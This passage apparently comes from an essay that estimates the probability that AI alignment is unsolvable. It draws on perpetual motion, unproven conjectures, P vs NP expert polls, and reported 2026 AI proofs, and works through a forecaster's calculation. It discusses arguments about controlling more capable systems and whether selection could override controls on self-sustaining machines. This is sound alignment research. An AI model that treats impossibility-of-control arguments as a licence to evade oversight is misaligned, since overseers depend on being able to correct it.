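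Ellen and Landry's argument that selection will eventually override any controls on self-sustaining machines is the best candidate for a real parallel with perpetual motion. It concerns the physical world, and if the machines must stay safe forever, making them almost safe isn't enough. A small yearly risk that never falls will almost certainly lead to failure eventually, just as a small loss of energy on each turn eventually stops a wheel.

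But Ellen's argument has no equivalent of the law of conservation of energy. Physicists can add up the energy entering and leaving a proposed perpetual motion machine and reject it without examining its parts. Ellen would need a comparable quantity, perhaps one that measures both how much selection acts on the machines and how much a controller can correct, and evidence that the first always exceeds the second. His argument is now roughly where the debate over perpetual motion was in 's Gravesande's time, when able people still disagreed about which quantity to add up. Physicists eventually found the right one, so Ellen could too. If he did, and the result also covered machines that people maintain and retire, the forecaster should raise her 2% for the existence claim a lot.

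### Whether history supplies a base rate

Ellen also suggests starting from a high probability. He argues that most engineering problems we can specify by combining things we want have no solution. We rarely hear about those, because people remember the inventions that worked.

He is probably right about combinations of requirements picked at random. Suppose there are a million possible designs for a machine, and each requirement independently rules out nine tenths of them. On average, 1,000 designs would meet three requirements and one would meet six. With eight requirements, there is about a 1% chance that any design meets them all. Someone who asks for a car that weighs 50 kg, carries 40 people and costs $10 has specified a clear problem that has no solution.

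But people usually choose engineering problems that look feasible rather than picking them at random, and they drop a requirement when they get stuck. The example also shows that a problem with more requirements is more likely to be impossible. A system that must share all our values, prove its own safety and stay safe forever while rewriting itself has many more ways to be impossible than one that must be useful and avoid catastrophe. Ellen's prior is therefore a much stronger reason to raise the probability of impossibility for strict definitions of alignment than for the lenient standard used here.

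Ellen gives examples of goals that people pursued for decades or longer before somebody proved them impossible. Some fit his point better than others. One example is a data store that always gives consistent answers and always responds, even when a fault splits its network in two. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that this is impossible, but engineers just choose which property to give up during a fault. For example, a cash machine that loses its connection can still pay out small sums and settle the accounts later.

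David Hilbert's programme to put mathematics on secure foundations also supports Ellen's claim that expert confidence is a poor guide. In September 1930 Hilbert said in Königsberg, "We must know. We will know!" Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before. Experts have also made the opposite mistake of believing that something possible was impossible, as when physicists trusted von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics for thirty years.

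Dardashti mentions a historical argument that points the opposite way from Ellen's. Physicists have got round von Neumann's theorem, Coleman and Mandula's, and a 1981 theorem that certain particles can't be simulated on a grid of points, which they escaped by adding a dimension to the grid. So perhaps they will get round today's theorems too. But Dardashti chose these cases to show how no-go theorems can fail. Theorems that everybody accepted at once, and that saved people from wasting their time, are less interesting to write about.

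Selection like this can produce almost any base rate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hard problems have no solution, a true rate of 10%. If historians remember one in ten of the unsolvable problems and one in a hundred of the others, their list will contain 10 unsolvable problems and 9 solvable ones, a rate of 53%. If they remember one in a hundred of the unsolvable problems and one in ten of the others, their list will contain 1 unsolvable problem and 90 solvable ones, a rate of about 1%. Nobody knows how strong either tendency is, so the forecaster shouldn't replace her 10% for the construction claim with a share counted from famous cases.

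## Learning from how mathematicians estimate unproven conjectures

Mathematicians have long had to judge single questions that nobody has settled, as the forecaster must here, since famous cases can't supply the probability. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). Most mathematicians would bet heavily that it is true, even though it is already either true or false and we can't rerun mathematics to see how often it comes out true.

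### Why probability theory has trouble with this

Under the standard rules of probability, a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. So anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. They must give Goldbach's conjecture 100% if it has a proof and 0% if it has a disproof, even if nobody finds either for a thousand years. A credence of 95% breaks the rules in both cases. The rules suit an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of their beliefs at once, which no person or computer can do.

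The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's probabilities only have to respect the logical connections that person knows about. For example, nobody has computed the 10^30th digit of π. Mathematics already determines it, but someone who can't work it out may give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. She can't give each of them 20%, because she knows that exactly one is right. Haim Gaifman formalized a similar idea in 2004, requiring consistency only over a limited set of statements and inferences.

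These proposals allow us to have a credence in Goldbach's conjecture, but they don't explain how to learn from experience with other mathematical questions. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, describes an algorithm meant to learn in this way. It gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and keeps revising those probabilities.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement, so if she gives it 50%, she will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

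Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 15 cents for a share in each statement of the form "the nth digit of π is 7". As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so the shares are worth about 10 cents each on average. A trader who sold her one share for each n would gain about 5 cents a share and could go on doing so forever. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor only if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, with a limit on how much it can lose, can earn unlimited profits. Her prices for digits she can't yet compute must therefore settle near 10 cents.

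The same condition also implies that a logical inductor learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood that a fast program can generate, often long before it could check the individual statements. The inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs as well.

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so a prediction market would never pay out on shares in them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid only on proofs, its prices would reflect provability rather than truth. Logical induction avoids this problem by considering every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with what is known so far, which lets an unprovable statement keep a probability above zero. The construction claim raises a similar difficulty, because a working method would refute it, but if it's true, it may never be possible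 to show that.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to questions whose answers are already fixed, and improve them over time. It doesn't give the forecaster a specific probability, because its guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor can have the wrong probability for any one conjecture for a very long time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

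### What experts believe about P and NP

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP, and his polls are the best record of what experts believe about an open problem. He published the results in 2002, 2012 and 2019, each about a year after collecting them. The counts below come from *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, by Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, and the table's last column is calculated from those counts.

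| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The share of all replies choosing P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%. *Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) describes this as increasing confidence, but the last column hardly changes. In 2002, 22 people answered "don't know". By 2019 nobody did, partly because Gasarch had switched to an online form that steered people towards yes or no. Among people known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019, compared with 87% of the others.

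A poll like this counts opinions without measuring how confident people are in them. If every respondent were 60% sure that P ≠ NP, the poll would show 100% agreement. *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018), by Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, gives P = NP a 20% probability. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2018), called this "nearly 20%" too high, though both would have answered P ≠ NP in the poll.

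According to Fortnow, Williams reasoned much as Emanuele Viola had. Viola argued that researchers have proved fewer important results about what algorithms can't do than about what they can, and that this might be because fast algorithms are more common than people think. Fortnow replied that we should expect this imbalance anyway, because showing that a problem is easy requires only one algorithm, while showing that it is hard requires ruling out infinitely many.

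Williams also gave probabilities for two stronger claims about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to "true" or "false". The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when each clause has only three variables. The strong version (SETH) is, roughly, that no method does much better than trying every combination when clauses are longer. He gave ETH 70% and SETH 25%. SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, so SETH could not be more probable than ETH, nor ETH more probable than P ≠ NP. The probabilities of the existence, construction and deadline claims are ordered in the same way. All three of Williams's claims could be summarised as "satisfiability is hard", but he considered the most probable more than three times as likely as the least.

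### What mathematicians count as evidence

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson responds to a critic who thinks that without a proof, the only honest probability for P ≠ NP is 50%. He asks whether the critic is also 50/50 on Goldbach's conjecture. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, thinks science can be too sceptical, and agrees with Aaronson that researchers in other fields would have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature by now.

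The main evidence for P ≠ NP is that attempts to refute it have failed. Thousands of problems in scheduling, logistics, biology and other fields are NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would refute it. People working independently have looked for such methods for decades, often with money at stake.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18, and there is a heuristic reason to expect it to hold for larger numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, and an even number of that size can be split into two parts in about 500,000 ways. If primes were scattered at random, both parts would be prime in roughly 2,600 of those splits. A counterexample would have no such split, which becomes less likely as the numbers grow.

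A conjecture also gains support when its consequences turn out to be true. In 1997 mathematicians showed that the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with how primes are distributed, implies that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved the same result without assuming the hypothesis.

Finally, researchers have proved that certain methods can't settle P versus NP. The natural proofs barrier, for example, shows that a large family of arguments for P ≠ NP would also break widely trusted cryptography if they worked. Aaronson's survey covers this barrier and a later one called algebrization. These results don't in themselves make P ≠ NP more likely, but they help explain why nobody has proved it, so the lack of a proof counts less against it.

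### Confident beliefs that failed

Checking many cases can make people far too confident in a conjecture. George Pólya suggested in 1919 that, up to any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the positive whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this is false, and the first failure is at 906,150,257. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases and applied the 3/n formula for clean tests would have put the failure rate below one in 300 million. The formula doesn't apply here because small numbers aren't a random sample of all numbers.

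The Mertens conjecture of 1897 lasted longer. It concerns a total taken over the whole numbers from 1 to n, skipping those with a repeated prime factor. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that for any n above 1, the total is less than √n away from zero. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding an n for which it fails. Nobody has found one since, even though computers have searched up to 10^16. Later work showed that one exists below e^(1.59 × 10^40), a number with about 7 × 10^39 digits.

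A heuristic model would have been a better guide here than the checked cases. If the additions and subtractions behaved like coin tosses, the total would eventually exceed √n. Checked cases are much more convincing when there is also a reason to expect the pattern to hold for numbers nobody can check, as there is with Goldbach's conjecture.

We can't infer from two failures how often mathematicians are wrong. Lipton thinks many problems turn out as people guessed, and gives the four-colour theorem as an example. To test calibration properly, we would need probabilities that mathematicians wrote down in advance. If they had given 95% to each of 40 conjectures and were well calibrated, about two should turn out false. Hardly anyone recorded such probabilities, and Lipton (2019) notes that there is little data on expert opinion about problems other than P versus NP.

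### How long conjectures stay open

There is more data on how long it takes to settle a conjecture. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which Bergal wrote for the research group AI Impacts, uses the group's list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still open after a given time fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 74% chance of staying open for another 50 years.

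Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and a conjecture may be famous because it was unusually hard. Other methods give different estimates. Lipton cites an estimate by Hisano and Sornette that implies about 2% of open conjectures are resolved each year, so only 36% would still be open after 50 years. Lipton compares this with a rule based only on a problem's age, under which a conjecture already open for a century has a 67% chance of staying open for 50 more years.

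These rates help the forecaster judge how far the lack of a solution to alignment should raise her probability that it is unsolvable. Suppose she treats the problem as 25 years old, and assumes that people solve solvable problems at these rates and never prove unsolvable ones unsolvable. With the 117-year half-life, a solvable problem would have a 14% chance of being solved by now, so the lack of a solution raises her 10% for the construction claim to about 11%. With a rate of 2% a year, her 10% rises to about 16%. Both results are probably too high, because few people worked on alignment for most of that time and nobody has had a superhuman system to study. The 5% chance of a solution she used earlier, which raised her 10% to only 10.5%, still looks reasonable.

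### What AI systems proved in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures within a few months, which provides an unusual test of what mathematicians had believed. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| Claimed result | Announced | Checks reported by early December | Did it go against common belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
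| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | May | Mathematicians' review, Lean | Yes |
| Smooth fluid flow can break down (Navier–Stokes) | September | Lean, but the code doesn't match the paper | Unclear |
| ETH is false | October | Lean, with expert review under way | Yes |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension | October | Expert study under way | No |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | October | None made public | No |
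| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | November | Lean, but no peer review | No |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Lean, with several independent checkers | No |

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. In May an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and presented a simpler version in a companion paper. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two Lean versions of the proof, both of which assume two older theorems without proving them.

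In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced faster algorithms for satisfiability. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's running time grows more slowly than the number of variables, which is enough to refute both ETH and SETH. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound, and two academics have written simpler versions of the argument. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Williams and the two researchers who introduced ETH are reviewing OpenAI's proof, though they wrote that their involvement shouldn't count as certification. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still called the results claims.

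If the proof holds, Williams's estimate was fairly good, since he had given ETH a lower probability than many of his colleagues would have. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that he felt vindicated. Nobody can say exactly how wrong the field was, because there has been no poll since Gasarch's in 2019, when a respondent suggested asking about ETH and SETH next time. P versus NP remains open, and OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

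The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, turned out as most mathematicians expected. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, the day after the announcement, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider awarding its million-dollar prize until at least two years after publication.

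Forecasters were much worse at predicting when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on the site Metaculus were for the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. In about a week afterwards, the probability on a betting market that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%, which Zvi considers an overreaction. People who were right about whether a conjecture was true could still be decades off about when someone would prove it. The forecaster should therefore be more willing to revise her 50% for the deadline claim than her 10% for the construction claim, because the deadline claim depends on dates.

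The other results need more caution. After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI has released its Kakeya proof, but is keeping the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of physicists examines it. The company Physical Superintelligence announced the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. That proof hasn't yet been independently peer reviewed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026).

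Both overturned beliefs were that something doesn't exist. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does much better than the known ones, and ETH is the claim that no algorithm avoids exponential time. People believed both largely because nobody had found anything better, and a single construction refuted each. The construction claim about alignment, that no method works, has the same form. So the failed attempts so far shouldn't make the forecaster raise her 10% much.

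She shouldn't lower it much either. Claims of this form are easier to refute than to prove, so the true ones tend to stay open longer. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible" and would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the disproof didn't provide.

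### What carries over to alignment

Mathematicians can be 99% sure of a conjecture because they agree on what it says. Before anyone accepted the Riemann proof, the people who checked it confirmed that the statement in the code was the hypothesis people had been discussing since 1859. Nobody could do this for "alignment is impossible", because it has no agreed formal statement. A Lean proof that no procedure meets certain conditions would not show whether those conditions describe what people need from a superhuman system. Most of the arguments examined earlier fail on that question.

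Alignment also has no equivalent of the 4 × 10^18 checked cases for Goldbach's conjecture. Researchers have studied many weaker systems but no superhuman ones, and results for weak systems may be as misleading as the first 900 million cases of Pólya's conjecture. They also have no trusted heuristic model for predicting what happens in stronger systems. Ellen's argument about selection and Hubinger's about reading a system's internal workings are attempts to provide one, but they support opposite conclusions and neither has been tested on superhuman systems.

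Alignment has few near-proofs, either that it is solvable or that it is impossible. Mathematicians often settle weaker versions of a conjecture first, as they did with the Kakeya conjecture in two and three dimensions. Proofs about small neural networks are a start for alignment, but nobody knows how many steps separate them from proofs about a superhuman system. Nobody has proved a barrier theorem that would explain the lack of progress, so a forecaster can't tell whether researchers are using the wrong methods or looking for a solution that doesn't exist.

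A credence in the construction claim should therefore be less extreme than the experts' credence in P ≠ NP. Suppose an optimist gives the claim a probability of 0.1% based on an argument, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a mistake or addresses the wrong question, in which case she would say 20%. Her overall figure should be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that her argument fails, so lowering the 0.1% would hardly change the total. Similarly, a pessimist who claims 99% should lower that figure to account for the chance that his argument fails.

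Williams's figures also show why a credence should come with an exact statement of the claim. His probability fell from 80% to 25% as the claim about satisfiability became stronger. The forecaster's 10% applies to the construction claim, judged by the lenient standard set earlier. If a colleague says 60%, she should ask what he means by a solution before moving towards his number.

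## Combining the evidence into one probability

The forecaster has been using 10% for the construction claim without deriving it. She can now estimate that probability from the arguments for impossibility, then adjust it for the lack of a solution so far. All the numbers in her calculation are invented, so readers who use her steps will need to substitute their own.

### A probability for each family of arguments

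An argument establishes the construction claim only if its proof is valid, its premises fit real AI systems, and people have no workaround. The forecaster estimates the probability of each condition and multiplies the three. She groups the arguments by whether they start from the halting problem, from computing requirements and finite testing, or from the difficulty of controlling something more capable than us.

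| Family | Proof is valid | Premises fit | No workaround | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | 99% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Computing cost and testing | 99% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Control | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |

Each figure assumes that the ones to its left hold. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a similar method to estimate the probability that a scientific argument is sound. It multiplies the chance that the argument's background theory is adequate, the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that its calculations are correct. An asteroid forecast, for example, could use the right theory of gravity but an inadequate model that leaves out a planet affecting the asteroid's path.

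Hardly anyone doubts Turing's proof, but the halting problem gets only 1% because developers can choose designs they know how to check. The 3% for computing requirements and testing comes mostly from testing, since the construction claim allows unlimited time. For control, the published arguments all have gaps, and 30% is the chance that somebody could repair one of them.

A proof that few people have checked deserves less than 99% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They add that a paper can be flawed without anyone retracting it. Mathematics may be more reliable than medicine, but a new preprint about AI has been checked far less than Turing's theorem.

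The chance that no workaround exists is easy to underestimate if possible workarounds are treated as independent. Suppose there are three possible ways around the control arguments: reading a system's goals from its internal workings, using weaker AI systems as overseers, and building a system that has no goals. If each has a 40% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 6.4%. But all three may depend on people understanding what happens inside the system. In that case they could fail together, and the chance could be as high as 40%.

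In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano notices the same problem in his own reasoning. He lists several "saving throws", or ways AI could turn out well even if something else goes wrong. They are correlated, because people too incompetent to solve alignment are also less likely to agree not to build dangerous systems. He adds that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

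### Allowing for overlap and for unknown arguments

If the three families are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.94, or 9.7%. If they overlap fully, so that the other two succeed only in cases where the control arguments do, it is 6%. The real overlap is probably partial. The arguments from testing and from control both work only if people can't learn a system's goals by looking inside it, which has little to do with the halting problem. The forecaster settles on 8%.

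The construction claim could also be true for a reason nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues give a general formula for this, which also lies behind the earlier example of an optimist whose argument might be flawed. If X is the claim and A means that the argument for it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The forecaster uses A to mean that at least one of the known arguments succeeds, which would make the construction claim certain. If all the arguments fail, she thinks there is still a 2% chance that the claim is true. With an 8% chance of A, her total probability for the claim is 100% × 8% + 2% × 92%, or about 10%.

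She can check her total of 10% against the historical cases. It means she sees a one in ten chance that alignment belongs with perpetual motion, rather than with goals that people reached another way or that seemed impossible only because of a bad premise. That is plausible, since most of the arguments about AI resemble theorems that people found ways around. To justify 60%, she would need to name an argument about AI that is as well supported as the conservation of energy, and to justify 0.1%, she would need to explain how she could be so sure that alignment isn't impossible.

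### Adjusting for the lack of a solution

Let q be the probability that alignment is unsolvable, judged from the arguments alone. Let F be the chance that past work would have produced a solution that people recognised, if a solution were possible. Once we take into account that nobody has found one, the new probability is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F)).

With q = 10% and F = 25%, the probability that alignment is unsolvable is 12.9%. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, alignment has no solution in 100 and has one in 900. In a quarter of those 900, or 225, people would have found the solution already. We know they haven't, so 775 cases remain, and the 100 with no solution are 12.9% of them.

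The 25% is higher than the 5% she used earlier. It comes from a model in which each tenfold increase in effort is equally likely to be the one that produces a solution. The estimate of tractability will use the same model. This choice is slightly pessimistic, as the table shows.

| F | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 30.8% |
| 90% | 52.6% |
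| 99% | 91.7% |

F has to reach about 56% before her probability doubles. So failure is strong evidence of impossibility only when people have tried so hard that they would probably have succeeded by now if the problem were solvable.

Alignment research isn't close to that point. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that the field has done about as much work as rocketry had by sometime between 1945 and 1954. In 1954 an American test missile had flown 200 miles and crashed, and most informed observers would have put a crewed Moon landing decades or generations away. It came 15 years later. The lack of a Moon landing by 1954 wasn't a sign that one was impossible, because nobody would have expected one by then even if it was possible.

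The same essay guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If that is right, F should be low, since work at that stage was unlikely to be finished by now. But the guess assumes that alignment can be solved, so it isn't evidence that a solution exists.

Christiano gives a reason to think F could rise quickly. If we made up algorithm problems at random, he says, many would be impossible. Of the possible ones, many would take a year to solve, and many of the rest would take ten or a hundred years. Few would be possible but take enormous effort. So if a clean mathematical problem is still unsolved after decades of serious work, it is more likely to be impossible. He expects messier problems, such as alignment, to take more work but to be impossible less often. He has also often seen problems solved after ten years of effort even though the first few attempts failed.

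The forecaster must count the lack of a solution only once. If she chose 40% for "no workaround" partly because nobody has found one, her 10% already reflects this evidence and she should skip the update.

### What people have published

Few people have published a probability that alignment is unsolvable. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports finding no academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable. One published probability is in *Alignment Risk*, a page where a private individual records a belief and their confidence in it.

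Other figures are easy to mistake for estimates of the probability that alignment is unsolvable in principle. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how hard alignment is compared with other problems in AI. Metaculus has several forecasting questions on related subjects, including *Will the control problem be solved*, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* and *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025).

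| Source | What the figure describes | Figure | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Risk*, January 2025 | Chance that creating an aligned superintelligence is impossible | 40% | Construction, perhaps existence |
| Baumann, in *On Controllability of AI* | Chance that "narrow" alignment succeeds | About 90% | Deadline |
| Christiano, in AI Impacts, August 2019 | Chance that people solve the problem on paper in advance | At least a third | Deadline |
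| Metaculus, December 2024 | Chance of solving the control problem before "weak" AGI | 1% | Deadline, but with an earlier date |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Chance that OpenAI announces a solution by mid-2027 | 1% | None: it predicts an announcement |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | Share of experts in 2029 who will think alignment techniques sufficient | 30% | None: it predicts opinions |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Share of respondents who think alignment is harder or much harder than other AI problems | 57% | None: it measures difficulty |

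A probability of success limits the probability of the construction claim, because people can't solve an unsolvable problem. Baumann's 90% leaves at most 10% for the construction claim, and Christiano's one third leaves at most two thirds. The 1% for solving the control problem before weak AGI leaves up to 99%, so it hardly limits the claim. That forecast may be low only because the forecasters expect weak AGI to arrive soon. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the question also counts methods of control other than alignment, such as constraining what an AI can do.

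The 40% in *Alignment Risk* needn't conflict with the forecaster's 12.9%. The main concern on the page is that nobody can specify "human values" rigorously enough for a powerful system to optimise, which suggests that the 40% assumes a stricter standard for alignment than avoiding catastrophe. The 40% is also only one person's opinion.

Chris Olah's graph of alignment difficulty includes a curve for the view at Anthropic. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, this curve has its main peak between the difficulty of steam engines and that of Apollo, and a smaller peak near "Impossible". Hubinger says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that his view is close to this curve. The graph gives no probabilities, but the two peaks suggest that some people treat impossibility as a separate possibility rather than as an extreme degree of difficulty.

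The probability of AI catastrophe is different from the probability that alignment is unsolvable. Christiano's 10% in the same interview is the share of the future's expected value that he thinks we lose by failing to align AI, and it matches the forecaster's 10% only by coincidence. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* gives 1.6% for catastrophe, and Dalrymple gives 5–8% for extinction. A careless company could cause a disaster even if alignment is solvable, and people could avoid one even if it is unsolvable by not building superhuman systems. Christiano said that even if he learned that AI built with current methods was impossible to align, he would be less pessimistic than MIRI, because people might choose not to build it.

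### Experts who chose their field because of their view

A poll of alignment researchers would probably understate the share of qualified people who think the problem is unsolvable, because those people have less reason to work on it. Suppose 1,000 people could do alignment research, and 200 of them believe the construction claim. If 5% of the believers and 25% of the others join the field, it will have 10 believers and 200 others. A poll of the field would find that about 5% believe the claim, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

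People who think alignment is easy also stay away or leave, as Garriga-Alonso did. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* makes a similar point about Anthropic, saying that people who worry less might choose another lab and some who worry more might refuse to work for any. Staff at AI companies have a financial interest in believing the problem is solvable, and someone known for an impossibility argument has a reputation to protect.

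A drawback of asking other AI researchers instead is that many don't know the alignment problem well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that only 47% knew the problem well or fairly well. Fewer knew more specialised ideas, such as scalable oversight. The safety researchers knew those ideas better but knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about ten respondents worked in safety, so the comparison is rough.

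The forecaster should therefore give more weight to experts' reasons than to how many of them agree. If twenty people believe the construction claim because of the same argument, she has only one argument to assess. Christiano says that hardly anyone in machine learning shares MIRI's intuitions or understands where they come from, and that people who study the dispute mostly end up understanding only one side, so agreement within either camp is weak evidence. The forecaster can learn more from an expert who changed sides after studying a particular argument, because that expert can explain what was persuasive.

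None of these figures gives the forecaster a good reason to change her 12.9%. Most of them are about something else, and she has already considered the arguments behind the rest.

### Common mistakes

Someone whose probability rises with every new paper may be counting one theorem several times. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites results on verifying general programs, aligning systems that can run any program, and predicting whether an action will cause harm. All three rest on the undecidability of the halting problem or close relatives of it. A reader who gave each one an independent 1% would reach about 3%, while the forecaster gives the whole family 1%. Readers can avoid this by tracing each proof to the theorem it uses before assigning numbers.

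Another mistake is to report a probability for the deadline claim as if it were for the construction claim. People who do this tend to cite races between companies, short timelines or the lack of a second chance. To check, we can ask what probability they would give if every government banned superhuman AI for ten thousand years. If it drops from 80% to 10%, the 80% was for the deadline claim.

People also mix up the guarantee and construction claims. In the discussion of *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a reader objected that we could create an aligned superintelligence by simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. The post's author agreed that alignment is possible at some level, and explained that the proof to look for is one showing that nobody can guarantee it. A poll that asked only "Is alignment impossible?" could misclassify this author's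 view.

A probability of exactly 0 or 1 is almost always a mistake. If q is 0, the formula for updating on failure gives 0 for any F below 100%, no matter how many researchers fail or for how long. If q is 1, it always gives 1. Someone who rounds to 0 or 1 can't name any observation that would change their mind. As Ord and colleagues point out, an argument that something is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the argument is sound.

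Giving a single figure is also a mistake when the evidence supports only a range. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* contrasts unprecedented catastrophes with asteroid strikes, for which models of orbits and a steady supply of new data would move every reasonable method towards a similar estimate. Alignment has no comparable models or data, so two careful people can give very different probabilities without either making an error.

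Christiano warned his interviewers that his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if they asked again. He also said he sometimes anchors on figures he has given before. To find out how unstable an estimate is, an interviewer can ask for the three factors separately on two different days, without reminding the person of their earlier answers. The interviewer can also ask for the probabilities of the existence, construction and deadline claims together, and check that they follow the order set out earlier.

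The forecaster can find her own range by repeating the calculation with other inputs she considers reasonable.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Computing cost and testing | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Control | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| How the families overlap | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
| True for an unknown reason | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| F | 5% | 25% | 25% |
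| Final probability | 2% | 12.9% | 34% |

Bates argues that averages mislead when we multiply probabilities that are each uncertain by a factor of ten or more. For example, if the chance that no workaround exists is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, the average is 20%, which is far from both. Someone who has to place a single bet should still use the average, but the range shows how much she could learn from further research. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the control arguments. If she raises her probability for that family alone from 6% to 15%, and treats the families as independent, her final probability rises from 12.9% to about 25%.

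## Discounting tractability by the probability

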